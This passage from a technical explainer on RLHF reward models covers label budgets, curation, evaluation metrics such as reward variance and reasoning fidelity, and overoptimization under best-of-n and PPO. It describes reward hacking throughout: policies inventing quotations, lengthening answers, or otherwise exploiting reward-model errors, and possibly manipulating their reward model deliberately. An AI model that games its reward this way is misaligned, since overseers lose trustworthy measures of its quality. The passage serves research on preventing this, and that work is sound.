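| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Buying only weak labels worked best on a very small budget, and buying only good ones worked best on a large budget. For budgets in between, a mixture did better than either. At $257, the best mixture was roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 good ones, with about half the money spent on each.

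The formula for random errors can't explain this pattern. It treats a good label as worth a fixed number of weak ones, so if weak labels are the better buy on a budget of $65, they should still be on a budget of $4,097. Mallen and Belrose attribute the pattern to the model learning most of what it can from weak labels, after which it gains more from good ones. A small model's mistakes are also likely to be systematic, and a larger model can learn them. Better weak labels, from a model with 4 billion parameters, made the mixed stage less pronounced.

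The training method also affected accuracy. Adding two worked examples to each prompt raised it from 70% to 75% at $65. Accuracy changed little when those examples had weak labels, but it depended substantially on the quality of the training labels.

It's unclear how well the dollar thresholds carry over to reward models. The weak labeller had trained on 8,000 correct labels, more than the largest budget in the table could buy, so the prices only simulate a cheap overseer. The tasks also had definite answers, which the larger model may have mostly known. The pattern seems more likely to carry over than the numbers: a developer can start with many cheap labels, and should switch to better ones when more cheap labels stop improving accuracy on a small, carefully checked test set.

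### Cleaning data that already exists

Developers can also improve labels that someone else has collected. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), Liu, Zeng and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million. People checked a small set of labels under a strict protocol. Language models labelled many more, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. The team trained a reward model on these labels, found the human-checked pairs it got wrong, and sent similar pairs for labelling. After eight rounds they had about a million pairs. They then used reward models and language models to decide automatically which of the remaining labels to trust.

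In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial reward model, while adding curated pairs brought steady gains. About 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of that version's data, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

Their experiments with human labellers are more useful for deciding what to pay for. The starting reward model averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks. When people saw only the conversation and the two responses, their curation raised the score by 0.4 points. When they also had a task description and guidelines written for each pair, the gain was 1.1. Under the full protocol, which added search engines, code execution and help from AI models, it was 3.2. The three sets of pairs differed by up to 0.6 points before anyone curated them, so the 0.4 could easily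 be chance, but the 3.2 probably isn't. Combining labels from several language models, without human examples to guide them, added just 0.1.

The finished model also seemed less influenced by style. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better answer when style favors the worse one, it scored 86.5%, against 49.3% for the team's earlier model of the same size. The new model was trained on far more data as well as better data, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from curation.

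Pan and colleagues' automatic cleaning method discards labels that conflict with those on similar responses. It made reward models more accurate when a fifth of the labels had been flipped, but the researchers acknowledge that it may struggle when the errors look like genuine patterns. If every engineer prefers longer summaries, the labels that favour length are consistent, and a filter of this kind may throw out the few that favour a better, shorter summary.

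Studies also differ on whether to reverse or remove suspect labels. Liu and colleagues got further gains by reversing labels that their process had rejected. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods by the policies they produced, and found that removing bad labels identified by several judges worked better than reversing them.

### Which mistakes better oversight can remove

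*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides labelling error into the difficulty of the item, the labeller's stable tendencies, and noise that varies from one session to the next. Asking the same labeller again in a later session reduces the effect of the noise but not of the labeller's tendencies. Asking a different labeller also reduces the effect of tendencies the two don't share. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) treats asking one person repeatedly as equivalent to asking a pool of people with the same average error rate, but this is valid only if a person's mistakes are independent each time.

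Repeated labels therefore remove mainly random error, and even then they may be poor value. If three engineers are each independently wrong 25% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 16% of the time. The developer then needs 2.1 times as many labelled pairs as with perfect labels, instead of 4 times as many, but pays three times as much to label each pair, so single labels on new pairs would be cheaper. Repeated labels make more sense when suitable pairs are scarce or when the developer can tell which labels to recheck. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* found that targeted rechecking was more effective than rechecking at random.

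Majority voting increases the error rate when most overseers share a mistake. If 70% of engineers miss the risk in the appendix, a majority of three will miss it 78% of the time. A critique that points to page 612 could reduce the individual error rate from 70% to 30%, and the labels would then favour the right summary. A debate could do the same, since the debater arguing against the smoother summary has a reason to mention the risk. The gains from Liu and colleagues' full protocol are consistent with this, because the labellers improved most when they could look things up, although the experiment did not use debate.

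Critiques and debates can also add systematic errors. If one critic model helps with every label, anything it tends to overlook may be missing from the whole dataset. Hosking and colleagues found that assertive wording hides factual errors from human readers, so a confident debater may be able to hide them from a judge.

Neither method can resolve ambiguity in the developer's instructions. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) found that better models and prompts reduced the errors specific to an AI labeller, but had little effect on errors caused by ambiguity in the task. If the instructions don't say whether the flood summary is for engineers or residents, the overseers may still disagree about which summary is better, even after a critic has found every missing fact.

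## Testing a reward model before training a policy on it

Before training a policy, a developer usually sets aside some of the labels, trains the reward model on the rest, and counts how often it picks the same summary as the overseer. This held-out accuracy is easy to measure, and most public rankings of reward models rely on something like it. It is good for rejecting bad reward models but much less useful for choosing between decent ones. A policy learns from the reward model's scores of the policy's own outputs, and accuracy on pairs from other sources may reveal little about how accurate those scores are.

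### How a small average error becomes a large loss

Liu and colleagues point out in their statistical survey of RLHF that a reward model error that is small on average can still cause large regret, the gap in true quality between what the policy writes and the best it could have written. This can happen because training favours whatever the reward model scores highest.

For example, suppose the starting policy invents a reassuring quotation from an engineer in one summary out of 1,000. The reward model scores these summaries 1.0 above all the others. It ranks the others correctly among themselves and gives them similar scores. Only about 0.2% of random pairs include a summary with an invented quotation, so the reward model's accuracy is at least 99.8%.

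In the exact solution to the penalized objective, a lead of 1.0 multiplies the odds of an invented quotation by e^(1/β). If β is 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000, and 96% of the summaries will contain an invented quotation. Raising β to 0.5 would keep that percentage below 1%, but it would limit improvements just as much.

### Accurate scores that are too close together

A reward model can also be a poor teacher without ranking anything wrongly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that training is slow when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the outputs a policy is likely to write. They compare two properties of a reward model r on a prompt x. Accuracy is the share of output pairs that r puts in the same order as the true reward r*:

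accuracy = P[sign(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) = sign(r*(x, y) − r*(x, y′))]

Reward variance measures how widely r spreads its scores over outputs y drawn from the policy:

variance = E[(r(x, y) − r̄)²], where r̄ is the policy's average score on x

The variance of the reward model's scores equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two outputs from the policy. It measures how large those differences are but not whether the better output scores higher, which is all that accuracy measures.

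Suppose the policy writes three summaries of the flood report, each a third of the time, and a developer has two reward models to choose from:

| Summary | True quality | Flat model | Sharp model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.49 | 0.2 |

The flat model ranks all three pairs correctly. The sharp model ranks B and C in the wrong order, so its accuracy is 67%. But the variance is about 0.00007 for the flat model and 0.19 for the sharp one.

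To see the effect on training, imagine a policy with one adjustable number, or logit, for each summary, where a higher logit means a higher probability. Gradient training changes the logit of y at a rate of

π(y) · (r(y) − r̄)

The part in brackets, called the advantage, is how much better an output scores than the policy's average. A's logit rises at a rate of ⅓ × 0.01 = 0.003 under the flat model and ⅓ × 0.6 = 0.2 under the sharp one. If we add up the effects on all three summaries, true quality at first rises 40 times as fast under the sharp model, despite that model's mistake.

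Multiplying every score by 50 would fix the flat model in this example, so Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. A reward model can still be flat on that scale if most of its range separates prose from gibberish and very little separates the summaries this policy writes.

"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? An Optimization Perspective" proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to variance^(−1/3), where the variance is that of the reward model's scores across the policy's outputs for a prompt. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower limit on training time is 10 times higher. The limit applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score. Low variance makes the gradient small and limits how fast it can grow, so training doesn't quickly escape the flat region.

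The variance of a reward model's scores depends on the policy, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. Suppose one reward model gives high scores only to summaries that quote the hydrology appendix, and another only to those that include a table of costs. A policy that almost never quotes the appendix gets nearly equal scores from the first reward model and learns very little from it, though it might learn quickly from the second. The opposite holds for a policy that often quotes the appendix but never includes a table.

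Razin and colleagues checked this by training Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, against several reward models, with a larger reward model standing in for the true reward. They varied how many of the reward models' training pairs came from the policy itself. The reward model trained only on pairs from the policy was 66% accurate on the policy's outputs and 63% accurate on a standard dataset. The one trained on no pairs from the policy was 59% and 76% accurate, respectively. A developer who tested only on the standard dataset would have chosen the second model, even though it was less accurate on the policy's outputs and the variance of its rewards was half as large.

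After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the standard dataset. These figures come from only a few reward models, including one deliberately built to be perfectly accurate but have low reward variance, so they don't show that accuracy usually does harm. That model did raise true reward more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes, training on one learned reward model worked better than training on the true reward directly, but with longer training the gains from learned reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

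A developer should not choose a reward model by variance alone, either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score. But because it was inaccurate, it did not produce the largest rise in true reward. In the first experiment, the best predictor was an average of variance and accuracy, with a correlation of 0.94.

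Best-of-n sampling differs because it uses only the ranking, so with the flat model it would select summary A every time, as it would with the true reward.

### Which mistakes matter to the policy

The logit formula also implies that some ranking mistakes matter far more than others, and Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) used it to work out which ones in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. If an output scores below the policy's average, training generally makes it rarer, so it usually matters little whether its score is slightly too low or far too low. An error on an output the policy almost never writes also has very little effect within a limited training time, because the formula multiplies the advantage by the output's probability. The invented quotations would therefore spread slowly at first, and a short run might stop before they became common.

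Some reward model errors help training. Suppose the policy writes a mediocre summary worth 0.6 half the time, an excellent one worth 1.0 in 1% of cases, and poor ones worth 0.2 otherwise. The average reward is 0.41. With perfectly accurate scores, the mediocre summary's logit rises about 16 times as fast as the excellent one's, because the policy writes it much more often. Shang and colleagues proved that training can stall around such outputs for an arbitrarily long time. If the reward model wrongly scored the mediocre summary at 0.2, only the excellent summary's logit would rise.

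They used this analysis to design versions of accuracy that weight each wrong ranking by how much harm it would do in training. With policies from three model families, these versions typically predicted the results of RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak. The proofs also assume a much simpler policy than a real language model. For now, the analysis is a reason to test reward models on the policy's own outputs, but it doesn't replace that testing.

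### What a benchmark score predicts

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues built *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of 1,865 prompts that cover factual accuracy, maths, safety, precise instructions, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. Except in that last group, each prompt has one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. The team then tested how well a reward model's score on the benchmark predicts its usefulness.

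Their best-of-n test covered 113 reward models. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that had not yet had preference training, wrote 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests. Each reward model picked one answer per question, and the researchers marked it. A reward model's average mark had a correlation of 0.87 with its benchmark score. The researchers chose a fairly weak model to write the answers because stronger models got so many of the 16 right that it hardly mattered which one a reward model picked.

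They also used PPO to train the same model against 17 of the reward models, and averaged the results over nine tests. The model scored 54.1 before this training.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine matched to the policy | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three matched but weak | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three built on a different model | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
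| Two trained on different prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The nine matched reward models' benchmark scores spanned almost 19 points, but the scores of the policies trained on them with PPO spanned only 1.2. The best policy scored 60.7 and came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score, while the policy from the top-scoring reward model reached 59.8. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint, or saved version, from runs with various settings, which may have hidden some of the differences. The benchmark did identify the weak reward models. The worst of them was trained on deliberately flipped labels, and using it lowered the policy's score to 38.0.

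The mismatched reward models are more worrying because their benchmark scores did not reveal the problem. Three of them started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model, although both descend from the same base model. These three had the highest benchmark scores and best-of-16 results of the 17 reward models, but the policies trained on them improved by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. Weakening the KL penalty did not fix this. Two others started from the right model but were trained on preference data whose prompts differed from those used in PPO, and their policies also fell short.

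It isn't clear why the mismatch does so much damage. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the model family they were built on, which might contribute. Based on Razin and colleagues' theory, a reward model built on a different model may also separate the policy's outputs less well.

Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model itself. Developers would apply the recipe to a model from their own policy's lineage, using their own prompts. This seems sensible and fairly cheap, since developers can reuse any labels they have already paid engineers for.

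*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, also found that a higher score on the original RewardBench did not necessarily lead to a better chat policy. How easily the policy could exploit the reward model mattered more. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy tended to raise its score by giving longer answers. Answer lengths were much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model, which also gave the best results.

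### Judges that reason before they answer

A generative reward model gives its judgement as text, so it can reason about two outputs before choosing one. This reasoning usually helps on benchmarks. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested whether it also helps when the reward model is used to train a policy to write stories.

They began with pairs of stories from Reddit and treated the one with more votes as better. They trained a gold evaluator with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 of these pairs, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used the gold evaluator to relabel about 22,000 other pairs and trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on the new labels. Some judges answered at once with A or B, and others wrote out their reasoning first.

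The researchers then used each judge to train policies with online DPO, a version of DPO that collects new labels during training. The current policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge picked one, and the policy trained on that choice. The researchers saved some of the policy's stories every ten steps, and the gold evaluator compared these stories to give each version of the policy an Elo rating.

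At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often than the answer-only judges did on the fixed set of Reddit stories. But policies trained with answer-only judges reached the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. When judge and policy both had 4 billion parameters, the gap was 135 Elo points (95% interval 49 to 241), equivalent to winning about 69% of comparisons. Only five of the eight gaps had intervals entirely above zero, and each curve came from a single training run, so the results support little more than the claim that answer-only judges usually train better policies.

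The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge also led to clear overoptimization. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own judge kept rising, while its rating from the gold evaluator fell from 803 to 501. Training the judge for longer didn't necessarily help. In a separate experiment, a version of the judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3% accuracy.

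Part of the explanation may be that two judges can make the same number of mistakes and still train a policy differently. In DPO, let Δ be how much more strongly the policy favours the better of two stories than the starting policy does. If the judge picks the wrong story, the gradient of the loss changes by β · ∇Δ, which has a different size and direction for each pair. Random mistakes would largely cancel out, but if a judge always preferred dramatic opening lines, its mistakes would all push the policy toward them. Raychev and colleagues couldn't check whether this happened because they hadn't kept the necessary data.

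The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two groups of judges were trained differently. The answer-only judges learned by supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers. The reasoning judges learned by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that here rewarded them for reaching the correct answer, whatever reasoning led to it.

The gold evaluator is a weak point too. It was trained on votes about stories written by people, and nobody knows how well it judges stories from a policy trained to score well with a similar judge. It was also an answer-only model from the same Qwen3 family, so it may have shared some of the answer-only judges' preferences. In the setting with 4-billion-parameter models, 94% of the stories from the answer-only judge's best policy had the same opening line, and few readers would consider that good creative writing. When a different and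 larger model compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42 of them, which is no better than chance.

Larger judges trained better policies, as rated by the gold evaluator, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, replacing a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the peak rating from 1,488 to 1,719. This fits the results in *Nemotron-Cascade*, and choosing a larger judge is probably safer than choosing one that is a point or two more accurate.

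### Right answers for the wrong reasons

If a judge explains its choices, a developer can check the explanations. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One reply is sympathetic and uses bullet points, and the other is cold and clinical. A judge that prefers the first reply because of its bullet points chooses correctly, but a policy trained on that judge's verdicts may learn to write bullet points instead of being kinder.

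They measured this in three steps. Gemini 3 Pro, a large Google model, first wrote a reference explanation for each labelled pair. It did so either from the correct label alone or, for the HelpSteer3 dataset, by combining several people's written reviews. It then picked out the deciding factors in the reference, such as a factual error, and checked whether the judge's explanation named them. Lai and colleagues call a verdict spuriously correct if the label is right but the explanation misses those factors. The fidelity score is the share of all pairs on which both are right:

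fidelity = label accuracy × (1 − share of correct verdicts that are spurious)

Judges with similar label accuracy can produce policies that perform very differently. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B had a label accuracy of 74.7% and Qwen3-14B had 74.1%. But 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts were spurious, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's, so their fidelity scores were 31% and 44%. Lai and colleagues used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. Both policies earned steadily higher rewards, but on outside tests the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

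Across all the judges, label accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.366 with the trained policy's average result, and the fidelity score had a correlation of 0.947. On the two other datasets, the correlations were 0.382 and 0.220 for label accuracy, and 0.924 and 0.963 for the fidelity score.

These numbers are impressive but probably make the fidelity score look better than it is. They come from only about seven judges, so one policy that collapses can change the correlation a lot. The judges' label accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, too narrow a range for accuracy to predict much. Lai and colleagues had also trained two of the judges to do well on the fidelity check. Gemini agreed closely with human annotators on 53 cases, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.90. But a judge's explanation may not describe what decided its verdict, and sometimes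 there are several good reasons to prefer an output.

The experiments that trained judges are more convincing. Rewarding Qwen3-14B only for correct labels raised its label accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised the share of its correct verdicts that were spurious from 40% to 47%. Rewarding it only when both the label and the explanation were right raised accuracy to 76.3% and lowered the spurious share to 29%. The policy trained with this second judge averaged 61.7, compared with 59.4 for the policy trained with the label-only judge and 53.9 before training.

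This might also explain Raychev and colleagues' result. Their reasoning judges learned from correct answers alone, the same kind of training that made Qwen3-14B's explanations worse. Raychev and colleagues hypothesize something similar. If this is right, the problem is how those judges learned to reason, and developers have reason not to give up on reasoning judges yet.

Developers usually discard critiques and debates once the overseer has chosen a label, but these could also serve as reference explanations. For example, a critic's note that summary B omits the risk on page 612 is the kind of explanation that Lai and colleagues had to ask Gemini to write.

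### What to check, and in what order

The cheaper tests can rule out a reward model before the developer pays for the expensive ones. A reasonable order is:

1. Test accuracy on the current policy's own outputs. The policy writes new pairs of summaries for the prompts it will train on, and the overseer labels them. At 50 dollars a label, 300 pairs cost 15,000 dollars and measure accuracy to within about five points. That is enough to detect a drop like the one from 76% to 59% in Razin and colleagues' experiment, but not to separate a 70% reward model from a 73% one. The result goes out of date as the policy changes. During training, a developer can instead track how well the reward model's advantages correlate with the overseer's.

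2. Look at the spread of scores. This needs no labels: the policy writes about ten summaries for each of a few hundred prompts, and the developer compares the variance within each prompt across candidate reward models, after putting them on a common scale. If a reward model is flat on most prompts, training it on more pairs from the policy itself may help. A reward model with a wide spread and poor accuracy in the first test is dangerous, because the policy will learn its mistakes quickly.

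3. Check the reasons. If the judge explains itself, someone can read 50 or 100 of its correct verdicts and count how many name the factor that decided the overseer's choice. A reward model that gives only a number has no explanation to read, but the developer can edit the outputs instead. If adding bullet points to a poor summary raises its score above a good one's, the policy is likely to discover this too. Stiennon and colleagues' comparison of summaries before and after labellers had shortened them was a test of this kind for length.

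4. Run best-of-n before a full training run. The reward model picks the best of 16 summaries, and the overseer compares it with one chosen at random from the same 16. If the overseer doesn't clearly prefer the reward model's pick, there is no point in training on its scores. Repeating the test with 64 and 256 summaries shows whether quality keeps rising with the score or whether the picks are just getting longer. Passing is not enough, however, since the Llama-based reward models in *RewardBench 2* had the best best-of-16 results and were still poor for PPO. The developer should also use a reward model from the policy's own lineage, and keep the first PPO run short enough for the overseer to compare its outputs with the starting policy's before paying for the rest.

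## Optimizing against a reward model and deciding when to stop

A reward model that has passed every test still makes mistakes, and a policy trained against it will learn to exploit some of them. Training usually improves the outputs at first, but overoptimization sets in if training continues long enough. The developer wants to stop just before then, but can't tell when that is from the proxy reward, because it keeps rising.

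### How selection finds the mistakes

In an example from their overoptimization study, Gao and colleagues gave a policy the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and used a reward model to pick the best answer. From 10 answers, it picked a sponge, which is correct. From 100, it picked a tornado, which it scored nearly four times as high as the sponge.

Part of the explanation is ordinary statistics. A summary's score is its true quality plus an error, and selecting for high scores favours both. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and average zero, then

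E[quality | score = s] = s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

For example, if the error has half the variance of quality, a summary that scores 3 has an expected quality of 2. Expected quality is lower than the score but still rises with it. If this were the only effect, more optimization would never do harm.

Quality falls when optimization also changes the kind of output the reward model scores. If longer summaries tended to be better in the labelled pairs, training pushes the policy towards summaries longer than any that were labelled, and the reward model keeps raising the score for each extra paragraph, even past the length an engineer would read. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same sequence in general terms. High scores go with real quality early in training, but strong optimization then moves the policy towards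 outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features dominate the score. Gao and colleagues think this shift accounts for most of the fall in quality in their experiments.

In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, whereas an overoptimized policy gets high scores from the reward model even on new prompts. Testing on held-out prompts therefore won't reveal overoptimization unless something other than the reward model judges the answers.

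### The gold-model experiment

Gao and colleagues avoided paying for a huge number of human labels by using a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained on human preferences. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers to a broad mix of instructions and labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized policies against each proxy, using best-of-n and PPO, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. On their scale, the starting policy averages 0 and one unit is a standard deviation of the gold scores.

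Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, a describes how fast quality improves at first, and b describes how fast exploitation reduces the gain. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, so the only justification for them is how well they fit. They chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right at the very start of training, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

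### Where the peaks lie

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2b·d. Setting it to zero gives

d = a/(2b), with a peak gain of a²/(4b)

With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, the gain peaks at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4. Solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 4 gives an n of about 147, and the gain there is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. The curve is quite flat around the peak. The best of 16 already gains 0.90, and the best of 1,000, well past the peak, still gains 0.95. The gain returns to zero only at d = 4, which would take about 24 million samples per prompt. With these numbers, sampling would become unaffordable long before best-of-n seriously reduced the gain.

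For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, which is zero at

d = e^(a/b − 1), with a peak gain of b · e^(a/b − 1)

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the gain peaks at 0.90 when d = 4.5, or a KL divergence of 20. Damage is much easier to reach here, because the gain returns to zero at d = e^(a/b), which is always about 2.7 times the distance to the peak. When Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. A run that peaked at step 1,000 would therefore lose all its gain by about step 2,700.

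KL divergence is a poor way to compare best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning produces much more of it. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods' curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) derives the largest possible increase in a reward model's score for each amount of KL divergence. On summarization and safety tasks, best-of-n came close to this limit, while PPO, GRPO and DPO stayed well below it. At the high end, best-of-n needed almost 10,000 samples per prompt to get close. The limit applies to the reward model's own score, so these results don't show which method exploits the model's mistakes least.

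### What moves the peak

With larger reward models, the fall began at a higher KL divergence. In the reinforcement learning runs, a stayed almost the same for every size of reward model, while b fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Because b appears in the exponent, a modest change in b has a large effect on the peak. In the example above, lowering b from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 106 and raises the peak gain from 0.90 to 1.55.

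More labels also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 labels four times made no difference, but using four times as many labels helped a lot. The 3,000 labels in the worked budget are only slightly above this threshold. The threshold may not apply to newer models. Gao and colleagues noted that some of OpenAI's internal results contradicted the finding that larger reward models needed just as many labels to do much better than chance, and Mallen and Belrose later got good classifiers from far fewer labels.

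There was also weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out labels withstood optimization equally well, whether they reached that loss by being larger or by training on more data. If this holds, a developer could make up for scarce labels with a larger reward model. But these reward models all came from one family and learned from one source of labels, so this result doesn't conflict with the finding that held-out accuracy is a poor guide when reward models differ more.

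Policy size mattered little. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher level and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. This is surprising because a larger policy might be expected to find the reward model's mistakes sooner. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both policies were far weaker than current models. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might break down for a policy capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model.

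### Rare outputs with enormous scores

The statistical argument above assumed normally distributed errors, which are almost never extreme. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studied heavy-tailed errors, where the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. In that case, a KL penalty may not protect the policy at all.

Suppose the starting policy has a 1/t³ chance of writing a summary that scores above t, and that these scores are errors. Now change the policy so that it writes such summaries with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves as before. The average score rises by about 10 or more, since 10/t times t is 10. The KL divergence is roughly

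(10/t) · log[(10/t) / (1/t³)] = (10/t) · log(10t²)

The KL divergence is 0.16 nats for t = 1,000 and 0.0003 nats for t = 1,000,000. At the larger t, even β = 100 would give a penalty of only 0.03, against a gain of 10. The developer would see a high average score and very little KL divergence, but 99,999 summaries in 100,000 would be no better than before.

This trick doesn't help when the errors are light-tailed. If the chance of a score above t is e^(−t), the same change requires about 10 nats however large t is.

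The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Reinforcement learning has to sample a rare, extremely high-scoring summary before it can make that summary more common. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly didn't find them. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normal. They then searched directly for token sequences with very high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have required 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by only 0.03. A stronger search might have found something worse, and they think future sources of reward could well have heavy-tailed errors.

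Clipping the scores to a fixed range would rule out heavy tails. This seems harmless for summaries, but it would be a bad idea for a task like trading shares, where rare huge losses are a large part of what the reward should measure.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then gradually relaxing the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. But Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality. For example, a reward model might be accurate on excellent and terrible summaries but erratic on middling ones. Nearly all the highest scores would then go to middling summaries that the model greatly overrated, even if its errors averaged zero at every level of quality.

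### The KL penalty

Lambert calls the KL penalty the main way to control overoptimization in practice. The penalty limits how much an error in the reward model can affect the policy. In the earlier example, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 kept the invented quotations rare, but it held back real improvements just as much.

Gao and colleagues found no sign that the KL penalty gives the developer a better final policy. With the penalty, the policy reached a higher proxy reward for the same KL divergence, but no higher gold reward. The penalty made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, much as stopping the run early would. They cautioned that this result might depend heavily on the training settings.

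A more recent experiment supports the same conclusion. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports training Llama-3.1-8B against a 14-billion-parameter judge that gave verdicts without reasoning, with a much larger model as the gold judge. The experimenters trained policies without a penalty and with four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. The policies exploited the judge in a similar way every time.

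*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a simple reason for such results. A penalty restricts the policy to a smaller region, but training still maximizes the wrong objective within that region. The paper also notes that some recent large-scale runs work well with no KL penalty. However, these were reasoning runs, and the one it describes in most detail used rewards from fixed rules, which leave less to exploit than a learned reward model does.

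Developers can also periodically replace π_ref with the current policy, so that the penalty limits only the changes since the last reset. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared this with a fixed penalty and with one that weakened on a matching schedule. The weakening penalty beat the fixed one on gold reward, and resets beat both. The paper's explanation is that resets keep the policy near a region where the reward model has so far been accurate. After many resets, however, the policy can end up far from where it began.

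Monteiro Paes and colleagues offer a way to choose β before any training. The starting policy writes many summaries of one report, the reward model gives each a score rᵢ, and the overseer gives each a quality qᵢ. The expected quality after ideal training is then a weighted average:

Σ qᵢ · e^(rᵢ/β) / Σ e^(rᵢ/β)

Repeating the calculation for smaller and smaller β shows where quality should peak. In their experiments, similar estimates usually needed up to 1,000 samples per prompt. At 50 dollars a judgement, 1,000 samples would cost 50,000 dollars for a single report, so the method suits AI judges better than engineers. It also can't account for outputs that don't appear in the sample, and training may make those outputs common.

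### Stopping when the overseer says so

The most direct safeguard is to save the policy at regular intervals and ask the overseer to compare each saved version's outputs with the starting policy's, on prompts not used in training. If the overseer's preference for the new outputs stops growing while the proxy reward keeps rising, training should stop.

In the worked budget, 200 comparisons at each of five checkpoints would cost 50,000 dollars, a third of what the developer spent on labels. Each measured win rate would be accurate to within about seven percentage points. That is too rough to locate the exact peak, but the developer doesn't need to locate it exactly, because the gain in the reinforcement learning example above stays within 10% of its maximum from a KL divergence of 9 to one of 42. The developer mainly needs the checks to catch the steep decline after that.

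Choosing the checkpoint with the highest measured win rate selects partly for noise. If all five checkpoints were equally good, the winner's measured win rate would be about four points too high. Running a fresh set of comparisons on the chosen checkpoint gives an unbiased estimate.

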